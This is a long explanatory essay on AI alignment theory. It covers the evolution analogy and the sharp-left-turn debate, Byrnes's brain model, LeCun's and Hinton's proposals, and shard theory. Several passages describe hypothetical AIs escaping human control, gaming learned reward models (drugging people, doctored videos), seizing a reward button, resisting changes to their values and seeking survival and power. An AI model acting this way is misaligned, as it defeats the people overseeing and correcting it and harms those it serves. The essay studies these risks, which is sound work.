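The analogy contains two pictures of people. In one, people don't maximize fitness. Soares defended this view in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), writing that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. In the other, people faithfully serve the drives evolution gave them. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that evolution supplied his hunger, and he worked out that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

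The claim that people don't care about fitness doesn't depend on the drive-and-planner picture, in which they serve their drives. A creature run by a jumble of habits that served no drive consistently would also fail to maximize fitness. So the very strong evidence that people don't care about fitness can't by itself show that they serve their drives.

Fasting doesn't fit the second picture well. People who fast for religious reasons still feel hunger but refuse to satisfy it, sometimes for weeks, whereas the sweetener user has found a clever way to satisfy a desire for sweetness. Hunger strikers have refused food until they died. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy for fifty years may feel sexual desire for most of that time.

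A defender can answer that the monk is following a stronger drive, since his community admires him and people have an innate drive for status or approval. This is surely part of the truth in many cases. But hermits keep vows with nobody watching, and a defender who then proposes a drive to please imagined onlookers could explain any behaviour that way. The monk's aim also involves ideas, such as God and a promise, that genes could not have specified. He had to learn these ideas before they could motivate him, though innate drives may have helped give them their force. Innate drives may therefore be one cause of his values, but that is a weaker claim than that his intelligence serves those drives.

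Chosen childlessness fits the second picture better, at least if there are many drives. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), argues that selection gave people desires for things other than children, and that people who have no children have "stayed loyal" to that mixture of desires. He also doubts that contraception created a wholly new situation. He argues that farming cultures had developed taboos against practices such as infanticide, and that contraception gave people a way around those taboos, which brought family life closer to its original conditions.

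Even the sweetener example supports the picture less than it seems to. A planner that served only the taste for sweetness would have no reason to prefer sucralose, because sugar is sweet too. People choose sucralose as a compromise between their craving and their wish to stay slim or healthy. In a more striking example, Yudkowsky likes chocolate but wishes it did less harm, and says he would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. A planner that served only the drive would have no reason to change it.

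### Whether fitness was ever the target

The first picture also has critics, who deny that people have failed at anything. Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits in particular conditions, such as a thicker beak where seeds are hard, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. The process does not aim at fitness itself. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* similarly describes evolution as a statistical fact about which ancestors reproduced. If selection favoured people who enjoyed sweetness, sex and company, then people who still enjoy those things have the traits it selected for.

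This objection weakens the word "misaligned" more than the warning. Developers intend the system to be helpful. If training strengthens whatever computations produced high scores, and those amount to a liking for approval, it is little comfort that the system's goals match what training reinforced. Still, Sotala's point suggests that developers would do better to ask exactly what their training reinforces.

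Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), instead accepts fitness as the standard and argues that humans meet it very well, since copies of their genes now exist in billions of bodies. Human extinction, the feared outcome for AI, would correspond to a score of zero, and nothing like that has happened to human genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly disputes the claim that people care about family, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes. It argues that propagating genes means passing on traits.

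Soares's observation about sperm banks is evidence against this. If people cared about spreading their genes, they would compete to donate as hard as they compete for university places, and they don't. The size of the human population could also be a by-product of wants that happened to increase it, and falling birth rates in rich countries suggest that the connection is weakening. Soares therefore also claims that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. He admits that this second claim is more controversial.

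Still, many parents love their children deeply, and have kept doing so through every change in technology. That love evolved only because it increased fitness. It is a more encouraging example than the sweetener for anyone hoping to build an AI that cares about people.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to a moment when an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize to many new domains while its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its makers intend, does not. The analogy with evolution provides a precedent. Human ancestors changed slowly for millions of years, then humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a period too short for much biological evolution, without developing a concern for fitness along the way. If a network's abilities grew like that, methods that had kept it well behaved might fail all at once, with no time to repair them.

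Quintin Pope, one of the main proponents of shard theory, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. He describes evolution as a process with two levels. Selection shapes the genes that build a brain, including its learning rules and reward circuitry, and the brain then learns over a lifetime. In most species, nearly everything the brain learned is lost at death, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes.

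Pope estimates how much this wastes. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then one person makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

while selection makes one. Once humans had culture, they could pass some of their learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, that would be about 120,000 updates' worth per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The comparison is rough, since one round of selection sorts a whole population and need not equal a single change in one brain. But the estimate could be a hundred times too high and culture would still be far ahead.

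On this account, human brains had been improving steadily as learners, without a sudden jump, and culture removed the bottleneck that had kept the results from accumulating. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they put most of their computing power into one large network and keep its weights. They don't train a billion small networks, delete each one and keep only a minor adjustment to the learning rule. Researchers have tried two-level training. Pope cites a method that spent 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner level than on its outer one, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level.

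Pope compares the evolution argument to worrying that new cars will explode because an earlier manufacturer's did. In the analogy, that manufacturer was run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from its explosions, because they can simply not use landmines.

### Learning within one life

Pope makes a similar objection to the part of the analogy about goals. The analogy usually treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, but no individual was trained in the first and then deployed in the second. A child born today learns from today's food, and comes to love ice cream because eating it sets off reward signals. The brains of hunter-gatherers and modern people come from separate training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that the two groups want different things.

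He adds in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that natural selection could not have acted against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers who see a model doing something they dislike can change its rewards or its data, whereas natural selection does not correct what a person learns during their lifetime.

Pope therefore considers learning within one life a closer match to AI training. The table sets the three processes side by side.

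| | Natural selection | Learning within one life | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes, including those that build the reward circuitry | Connections in the brain | The network's weights |
| How often | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second | At every training step |
| Source of the rewards | None, only differences in reproduction | Circuits that the genes build | A scoring rule that developers choose |
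| What lasts | Genes | Whatever culture passes on | Weights, which developers can save and copy |

Comparing AI training to a person's lifetime learning instead of to evolution also changes the drive-and-planner picture. In the evolutionary analogy, evolution installs the drives and the brain learns how to serve them. AI training has no separate stage that installs drives. Developers choose a scoring rule, but the rule stays outside the network, and the same updates shape both what the network knows and any aims it has. In the new analogy, the scoring rule corresponds to a person's reward circuitry, and the network's aims correspond to the values the person acquires. The main question is then how reward turns into values, and the fact that evolution selected for fitness but produced drives such as hunger doesn't answer it. Pope says in a footnote that lifetime learning isn't very informative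 about AI either, only more informative than evolution, which he calls a "stupidly low bar".

Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress. AIs might speed up AI research, a forecast in 2023 that is now under way, or they might seek out training data that gives them new skills. Pope thinks the second is riskier, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, and those values might drift if the model repeatedly chose its own data. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to leave time for experiments. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicts that no advance would ruin any of the techniques. Anyone can test this by pairing a technique with an advance and measuring whether the technique still works. He makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure.

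### The replies

In an October 2023 response, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that identifying the cause of the human jump does much to rule out a jump in AI, since something else could cause one. He thinks the feedback loops that Pope allows for, in which AIs improve AI research or their own data, could lead to much the same result.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor match for AI training, but his January 2025 review of the dispute responds to Pope's account of how humans became so versatile. Pope holds that they did so by expanding their "training data" through science. Byrnes replies that people produced this data themselves, by trying things, arguing and noticing which ideas made sense together. An AI that could learn in this open-ended way might likewise learn a great deal without new data from its developers, and it would encounter ideas and options that their feedback had never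 covered.

A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether models that reason at length before they answer bring back the two-level arrangement when the chain of reasoning is very long and developers don't intervene during it. Another replied that training can adjust the weights in response to the reasoning, whereas selection can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also begins each chain with what it already knows about human values, unlike a newborn, which starts from nothing.

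Mowshowitz and Byrnes make the stronger case about speed. Pope shows that one cause of a jump is missing from AI development, but not that every cause is. Mowshowitz and Byrnes's replies still don't restore the evolutionary argument about goals, because a system could keep or lose its values whether it learns quickly or slowly. Which outcome is more likely depends on how a learner extends its values to things it has never encountered, and the history of selection offers little help with that.

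### What the analogy can still show

Even if Pope's criticism is right, human evolution shows that a process can select for an outcome very successfully, for a very long time, and still produce minds that don't care about that outcome. This means nobody can infer a system's aims from its training score. We can't estimate from this example how often selection produces such minds, because it is a single case and its two-level structure made the result much easier to get.

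The analogy with evolution is an odd argument for expecting a superintelligence to have one simple goal. Natural selection applied about as simple a standard as possible, yet it produced creatures who want sugar, music, revenge, grandchildren and mathematical truth. If training resembles evolution in this respect, it should produce a similarly cluttered set of goals. Yudkowsky has said since 2007 that evolution gave humans many different goals, and he was glad of this because he found the prospect of a universe full of efficient replicators dismal.

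Supervised breeding might be a fairer comparison than natural evolution. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, suggested in 2022 that people imagine a programme that bred humans for friendliness, with the smartest of the friendly ones running it carefully at every stage. He thought the programme might well keep producing friendly humans until their abilities far exceeded those of people today. Dog breeding is the closest real example. Breeders selected for tameness and got dogs that seek out human company. They also selected for flat faces in pugs, many of which struggle to breathe as a result.

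## Brain models in which built-in drives steer a learner

If learning within one life is the better comparison for AI training, it matters how the brain's rewards shape a person's values. Steven Byrnes offers a detailed hypothesis about how they do, meant both to explain people and to guide work on AI systems that might one day work like brains. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk finds support for the hypothesis in neuroscience but calls it "far from validated in its details".

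### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch, whose output is useless until they learn from experience, and parts that don't. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he puts the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and striatum (a deep region that helps select actions) in a Learning Subsystem that takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify most of its circuits, and experience changes them relatively little.

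Byrnes compares these circuits to the rules in tax software, where a programmer has to write a separate line for each state's forms. One rule might make a poorly fed animal feel hungry, increase its reward for finding food, reduce its fertility and dull its pain. Some rules produce behaviour without learning. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run, so they don't have to learn to flee hawks by trial and error, which could kill them.

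Other rules train the learner. The cortex seems to run similar learning algorithms in squirrels and people, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win the respect of their colleagues. Byrnes thinks the main reason is that their Steering Subsystems send different rewards. To send them at the right times, the Steering Subsystem needs its own senses, because genes can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent a hawk or a face. Visual signals therefore go both to the visual cortex, which learns, and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which mostly doesn't.

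### From a taste to a plan

Byrnes's main example is his own wish for a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and has wanted ever since.

Taste signals from the first bite take two routes. One leads to the cortex, which adds the flavour to its world model. The other leads to the brainstem, where inborn circuits respond with saliva, hormones and a faster heartbeat. These circuits also produce a strongly positive valence, Byrnes's term for the brain's overall assessment of whether the current thought or situation is good or bad.

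Meanwhile, a set of learned predictors has been guessing what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors and supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts salivation, another crying, another valence. They get their input from the cortex, so they can use any concept that is active there. Before the bite, they predicted a mild reaction. The Steering Subsystem then sends them the actual one, and they adjust. A simple rule for this kind of learning is

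new prediction = old prediction + α × (actual reaction − old prediction)

where α sets the speed of learning. If the valence predictor expected 2 and got 10, and α is 0.5, it will predict 6 next time. The adjustment strengthens its connections from whatever concepts were active, which include the idea of eating this cake. From then on, merely thinking about eating the cake makes the predictor's output rise. Brainstem circuits with no concept of cake have helped to produce a wish for a particular kind.

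The cortex turns the wish into a plan by generating one thought after another. A thought with high valence lasts and can start to control behaviour, while a thought with low valence gives way to a new one. An idle memory of the cake has a slightly positive valence. The thought that a birthday is coming up, and that the family might take a hint, has a higher valence because it brings the cake closer. Deciding to drop the hint has a higher valence still. The sequence therefore tends to run from daydream to plan to action.

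Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this last step. One reader pointed out that a vivid fantasy of eating the cake should activate the concept much more strongly than searching a map for a cash machine, although only the search leads to cake. Byrnes replies that people can tell a fantasy from a workable plan, so the cortex must contain some signal that distinguishes them, and the predictors can learn to use it. In January 2026 he dropped his earlier, more specific account of that signal, which leaves the model better at explaining why a person wants cake than how they plan to get it.

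This kind of model explains some ways people differ from an ideal planner. Someone who feels sick may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though they know the nausea will be gone by then. The predictors predict that the plan leads to eating, and the Steering Subsystem reacts to that prediction based on the body's current state. An expected-utility maximizer would count only next week's enjoyment.

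### Old brains and cell types

Byrnes says the model looks a little like MacLean's triune brain, but he separates the parts by how they work and doesn't claim that one is older. Even fruit flies seem to have both parts. Their smell signals go to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. Both subsystems have grown and become much more elaborate in our lineage since it split from the insect lineage, but Byrnes thinks flexible, intelligent behaviour depends on a very large Learning Subsystem. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a person's.

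Byrnes also avoids MacLean's division between emotion and reason. In an example from Asterisk, a researcher makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire and feels ashamed. The emotion needs both subsystems, because the concept of an admired scientist is learned but the unpleasant reaction is innate. The model can also treat the lamprey circuits that turn the animal towards small objects and away from looming ones as reflexes of the Steering Subsystem. Cisek's doubt about a thinking stage between perception and action is harder to reconcile with the model, because Byrnes's cortex generates thoughts that other circuits then evaluate.

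The newest evidence for the division comes from catalogues of cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review atlases in which several teams classified cells from the whole mouse brain by the genes the cells use. The teams found the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex. The cortex, striatum and hippocampus consist largely of the same few types repeated many times.

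Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which the number of cell types *T* in a region grows with its number of neurons *N* as

*T* ∝ *N*ᵏ

They report that *k* is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. For illustration, a region with twice as many neurons would have about 1.4 times as many types if *k* were 0.5, and about 2.8 times as many if *k* were 1.5. They argue that a general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of one design, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, whereas each innate behaviour needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while other circuits check that the animal isn't breathing in.

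The atlases fit Byrnes's theory well, but they are weaker evidence for its claims about motivation. The brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, sleep and temperature, and would need many specialized cells for these jobs even if they sent no rewards to the cortex. Chen and Macosko's interpretation of the atlases is also not independent, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring it and thank him for help with the writing. The stimulation experiments they cite bear more directly on motivation. Activating particular groups of cells deep in the brains of rodents can produce thirst, itch or something like loneliness, and stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. These experiments show that these regions can trigger motives, including social ones, but not that every motive starts there.

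### What the innate drives supply

Byrnes believes that every motive ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. This is the part of his model that most resembles the drive-and-planner picture, because the goals come from a source separate from the learner, and the learner would acquire different goals if that source sent different rewards.

But the model also differs from the picture. The Steering Subsystem isn't simple, because it contains many separate drives that often conflict. Nor does it contain the explicit goals people would name if asked, such as getting out of debt, because it has no concept of things like debt, popularity or soy sauce. Byrnes distinguishes these goals from innate drives and says they form through a long interaction between drives and learned concepts.

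He also doesn't regard either subsystem as an agent with plans of its own, and he compares them to two gears in one machine. If someone considers having surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem, the predictors convert the thought into signals that the hardwired circuits can use, and the person goes ahead if the resulting valence is high. The circuits don't understand that the plan is to change them. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would resist such a change because its planner understands the goal and can foresee what the change would do to that goal.

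Drives also have limited control over moment-to-moment decisions, even if all motivation originally comes from them. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem often uses the learned predictor's output as the actual valence. It overrides that prediction when it has other information, such as pain, a taste or the sight of a snake. Choosing a career provides little such information, so learned predictions mostly guide the choice. Innate drives produced those predictions and can correct them when real rewards arrive, but a value that rarely leads to a clear reward or disappointment might go uncorrected for decades.

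Byrnes argues that innate drives lie behind both a hunger striker's wish to eat and the striker's wish for freedom. If we ask why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing creases out of banknotes, each answer invites another "why" until the striker reaches something that simply feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks that feeling has to come from an innate drive. He adds that if programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-learning program, to zero in every situation, it would act randomly forever and would never start fighting for justice.

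The MuZero example supports the claim that a reward-driven learner needs some reward to acquire any aims. The chain of whys shows that reasons end somewhere, but they could end at a learned value whose original rewards stopped long ago. The claim that every motive has an innate origin is also hard to check. Byrnes says science can't yet identify the innate circuits behind his occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. For most human motives, then, the claim rests on a theory of how learning works, and nobody has traced the path from drive to motive.

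### Intelligence without kindness

Byrnes sorts possible drives into three categories, according to whether intelligence requires them and whether people have them:

- **Category A** covers what a learner needs in order to become generally intelligent. Curiosity probably belongs here, perhaps along with a tendency to attend to people and language. A learner with undirected curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever.
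- **Category B** covers the other drives in a typical person, including hunger, disgust, awe, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness.
- **Category C** covers everything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

Byrnes expects AI developers to include category A because nothing works without it, and to add drives from category C because they are easy to write and get results. A drive to increase a bank balance would work well until the system was clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. Developers would leave out the social instincts, since nobody knows how the brain implements them. He therefore expects brain-like AI to have inhuman and dangerous motives unless people work to prevent it.

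The forecast depends on kindness belonging in category B. If social instincts were necessary for intelligence, developers would have to include them to get a capable system. Byrnes's main evidence that they aren't necessary is high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple well, and says they understood the world, themselves, language and science, and could make elaborate plans that succeeded. They could answer questions about honour and justice correctly, but had no wish to act on the answers. An AI that could do everything they could would count as generally intelligent.

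Two acquaintances are a small sample, but one brilliant person without normal concern for others would be enough to show that the combination is possible. However, Byrnes concedes that these people have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. They also grew up among people and learned language from them, and his own category A may include an innate interest in human faces and speech. The example therefore can't show that a mind with no social drives would become intelligent. It still supports the narrower claim that great ability can go with very little concern for others, because a swindler can find people fascinating without caring what happens to them.

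It is less clear that the missing concern comes from a missing innate drive. Byrnes gives other examples of general intelligence with unusual social instincts: people with schizophrenia, and SM, a patient with no amygdala and almost no negative social emotions. But he places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, and Chen and Macosko report that the genetic risk for schizophrenia is concentrated in cells of the cortex and striatum, which are also learning regions. Byrnes could answer that damage to the learned predictors would cut intact social instincts off from the concepts that normally trigger them. That would fit his model, but it would also mean that an AI with a working social drive could still fail to care about people because of a fault in how it learned.

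A different objection is that children might absorb kindness from the people around them, as they absorb grammar, without any special drive. Byrnes replies that people in every culture know they could be cruel or dishonest, so being kind is a choice and needs a motive. He thinks children copy others because they want to, often out of admiration. His reply makes it unlikely that kindness is just an unnoticed habit, but it leaves open how much of what people value comes from the culture and how much from the drive that made them want to copy it.

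The argument may also apply only to some kinds of AI. Byrnes thinks that language models won't reach general intelligence and that developers will eventually turn to something more like the brain. Asterisk observes that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model won't be very relevant to AI safety.

### Opposite conclusions from a similar split

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and computer designer, also divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies drives, but he concludes that intelligent machines needn't be dangerous. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". In Byrnes's paraphrase, a cortex alone is like a map on a table, and greed and the urge to survive come from the old brain. Hawkins is trying to reproduce only the cortex.

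Byrnes accepts each step but points out that nobody plans to build only a map. An AI that does useful work needs something to decide which thoughts are worth having and which actions are worth taking. Its safety therefore depends on this steering part, which Hawkins doesn't describe. Byrnes also finds Hawkins inconsistent. Hawkins identifies "we" with the model in the neocortex and describes us as trapped by a brutish old brain that could ruin our hopes for a better future, but if the neocortex has no goals, it can't have hopes either. Hawkins, like many people, seems to have credited the cortex with the motives he approves of.

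In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an AI with a world model, a planner and a cost module, which is the source of its goals. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort and has two parts. The hard-wired intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to a robot's body. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent looks for actions that keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

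LeCun's design closely matches the drive-and-planner picture. The goals have their own module, which training can't alter, and everything else in the system serves them. LeCun wants the module fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't drift in a bad direction. The title page of his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes systems that can learn and plan "yet are steerable and safe". He thinks people could stay in control because of the same separation that makes the paperclip maximizer frightening.

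Byrnes replies in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that some of the costs LeCun suggests, such as hunger and pain, would give an AI reasons to escape human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people might not recharge it, would do better to control the power supply itself. LeCun also suggests social costs, so that the AI would enjoy praise and find human pain unpleasant. His paper doesn't explain how to program them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details.

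In Byrnes's version, people watch videos from the robot's cameras and score them from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the scores, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The AI could get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. It might also edit videos until an odd texture produced an extremely high score. The frozen network may wrongly score scenes unlike those in its training data, and the critic may wrongly estimate the cost of plans unlike any the AI has tried. A capable planner makes both problems worse, because a search for low-cost plans tends to find those whose cost the system has underestimated.

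Byrnes admits he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind, and a better design might avoid these particular failures. But he identifies a real weakness in relying on a fixed module. Making it immutable prevents drift, but also preserves any mistake in what it measures.

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is much more worried than LeCun, yet he has proposed a similar remedy. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports an August 2025 talk in Las Vegas where Hinton predicted that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Both are instrumental goals of the kind Omohundro described. Hinton said developers should give such systems "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate them. He argued that a baby's control over its mother is our only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent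 one.

LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. According to The Decoder, he wants to build in empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In an earlier post quoted by Futurism, he pointed out that political and business leaders often have advisers smarter than they are, and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

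But empathy and subservience can conflict. A mother who gives in to her baby's crying also stops it from crawling towards the stairs, and she makes nearly all the important decisions in its life. An AI that cared for adults in this way might protect them very well while leaving them little say over their own lives. If it always obeyed, it would sometimes have to help people harm themselves or each other.

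Hinton's proposal also depends on the maternal instinct lasting. In Las Vegas he said that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This reassurance relies on the argument that an agent guards its goals. By October 2026 he sounded less sure. At a science festival in Tenerife he again called for AI that cares about people, but EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* relays a report that he questioned whether a protective drive could survive in systems able to change their own code.

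The more immediate obstacle is that no one yet knows how to write such a drive. Hinton acknowledged this in Las Vegas, according to Entrepreneur, and urged researchers to work on it. Byrnes agrees that it should be possible, since most people's brains contain circuits that lead them to care about others, and neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting. But an AI developer would need to know how such circuits lead a learner to care about its young, not just about the sights and sounds that usually come from them.

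## Shard theory: values as learned circuits

Byrnes's account doesn't fully explain how crude rewards, set off by a taste or a sight, lead to values as abstract as concern for a child's future. In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays, Quintin Pope, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and colleagues (2022) try to explain this. They start from a brain much like the one Byrnes describes, with a cortex that learns from scratch and inborn circuits that send it rewards, but they put a person's values in the learned part. Pope and Turner describe human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics" (quoted in *Shard theory is it true for humans*), meaning rules of thumb that apply in particular situations. A shard is a learned circuit of this kind, which steers behaviour when certain contexts activate it.

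### From a sweet to a shard

David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, describes how the first shards might form. A baby moves almost at random until, one day, a lollipop ends up on its tongue. Inborn circuits detect the sugar and send a reward. These circuits can't distinguish the brain activity that got the lollipop there from other recent activity, so they might strengthen everything that started in the last 30 seconds, including both moving an arm towards a red disc and twitching a foot. Later rewards keep strengthening the reaching, because it helps the baby get more lollipops, but they don't reliably strengthen the twitch.

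The update rule for a trained network shows the same process in numbers. Suppose one parameter θ controls whether a child reaches for a sweet it can see:

P(reach) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the child reaches half the time. For this formula, the rule says that a rewarded reach changes θ by

change in θ = α × R × (1 − P(reach))

With a step size α of 1 and a reward R of 1, the first rewarded reach adds 0.5 to θ, which raises the probability of reaching from 0.50 to 0.62. The second adds about 0.38 and raises it to 0.71. If the child doesn't reach, it gets no sweet and θ doesn't change.

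Suppose a different parameter controls whether the child opens the cupboard where the sweets are kept. The probability of that is 0.10 before the two rewards and still 0.10 after them. A planner that wanted sugar and knew about the cupboard would go there too. The rewards have only made the child more likely to do a particular thing in a particular context.

In real networks, however, most parameters affect behaviour in many contexts. Suppose instead that θ is the sum of two weights, one active whenever a small red object is in view and one active only for sweets. Both start at zero. A single rewarded reach for a sweet adds 0.5 to each, so the probability of reaching for a sweet rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The probability of reaching for a red ball also rises, from 0.50 to 0.62, although the learner has never been rewarded for reaching for a ball. How far a new habit spreads therefore depends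 on what the learner already treats as similar.

Small circuits can also join into chains. If crying brings a parent with a lollipop and the child then reaches for it, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Udell thinks typical shards are large chains of these simpler circuits.

### Concepts and bids

Rewards are too rare to teach a child much about the world, so the theory also relies on a second kind of learning, in which the cortex constantly predicts what the child will see and hear next and corrects its errors. The child thereby acquires a world model with concepts such as shops, pocket money and other people's feelings. Those concepts are active when later rewards arrive, so reward links them to the existing circuits. A shard that once responded only to a red disc can now respond to the thought of a shop around the corner. Pope and Turner expect most shards to end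 up directed at things in the world model, such as sweets or friends, rather than at reward or raw sensation.

Once the child can plan, shards influence which plan it adopts. Shard theorists call this "bidding", but the term doesn't imply that a shard is a separate agent inside the brain. A shard that favours juice might bring up a memory of juice when such memories have previously led to plans that got the child juice. In the usual version of the theory, the shard does no planning of its own.

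Suppose a girl is considering whether to take her sister's sweet or ask for half of it. Her sweet shard adds 3 to the first plan and 1.5 to the second. Another shard, which formed as she played with her sister, subtracts 4 from taking the sweet and adds 1 to asking. The totals are −1 and 2.5, so she asks. If her sister is in another room and the second shard is only a quarter as active, taking the sweet scores 3 − 1 = 2 and asking scores 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so she takes it. Her sister will be just as upset, and may be just as likely to find out. The weight the girl gives her sister's feelings depends on the context, whereas an agent with a fixed utility function that counted those feelings would give them the same weight in both cases. These numbers are invented, and the theory doesn't specify how bids combine.

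### What genes can't locate

Turner's main argument against inborn values is that genes have no way to locate the concepts those values would involve. He compares the genome to engineers who want a network to value trees. Before training, the engineers can't know which weights will represent trees, or how, so they can't write a utility function that counts the trees in the network's world model.

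According to Turner, the same obstacle applies to the concept of death. A child forms this concept after birth, in a cortex that started out random, and where and how the brain encodes it probably differs between people. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Nor can they specify one that directly detects when someone is thinking about cheating on a partner or believes that a stranger has high status. They can specify circuits that use signals arriving at predictable places. For example, a circuit attached to cells in the retina could send a reward in response to the rough pattern of a baby's face.

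Turner argues that a circuit could not find everyone's concept of a person by checking the same place in the brain, because people blind from birth develop a very different arrangement of brain areas. Such a circuit would miss their concept of a person, and yet they care about others.

Turner has become less confident in this argument, which supports much of shard theory. He first gave less than a 4% chance that genes had found a way to detect several of these complex thoughts. By October 2024 he had raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that confines some of a network's updates to chosen regions. This lets engineers know roughly where a concept will form, and genes might be able to do something similar.

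Turner's argument is against inborn values that contain learned concepts, but it leaves plenty of room for inborn influences on which values people learn. In Byrnes's model, learned predictors become connected to whatever concepts are active when an inborn circuit reacts, so genes need not specify where any concept is in the brain. Byrnes thinks the facial reaction of disgust is innate, while the concept of disgust and most of the things that provoke it are learned. Genes could similarly give nearly everyone a fear of death if ordinary experience reliably connects the idea of death with something the inborn circuits can detect.

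### Reward is not the optimization target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, another essay in the series, Turner disputes the assumption that a system trained with reward will come to want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward to the completed task when it can have only one.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the network's computations at that moment, which mostly concern the rubbish, the bin and the movement of the robot's arm. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could seize the button and press it all day, but that would train it to press buttons, and the bins would stay empty. A robot that already cares about putting rubbish in bins therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

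Udell makes the same point about heroin. Most people know that it would activate their reward circuitry enormously, and most don't take it. They can foresee that it would create a powerful drug shard and that they would then neglect their family, work and friends. They value these things now, so they decide against taking it. Their refusal would be hard to explain if their goal were reward itself.

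Turner argues that real learners don't meet the conditions of the textbook theorems that guarantee some learning algorithms find the behaviour with the highest reward. One such condition is trying every action often enough, which would already have made a person an addict and would soon wreck a robot.

The heroin example has the same structure as Omohundro's argument that an agent guards its goal. So shard theory doesn't remove this reason for an AI to resist its developers. Pope pointed out that Turner's robot might well seize the button to stop anyone else from using it to change its values, in which case it would be seeking power but not reward.

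Critics reasonably object that training favours networks that get high reward, so it should favour those that aim for it. Turner answers that training gives equal favour to aiming for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward only when rubbish lands in the bin, aiming to put rubbish there works as well as aiming for reward. But this answer weakens as training becomes more varied. If a network has to solve mazes, write sonnets and repair software, few things accompany reward in all three tasks except the score and whatever produces it. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward for this reason.

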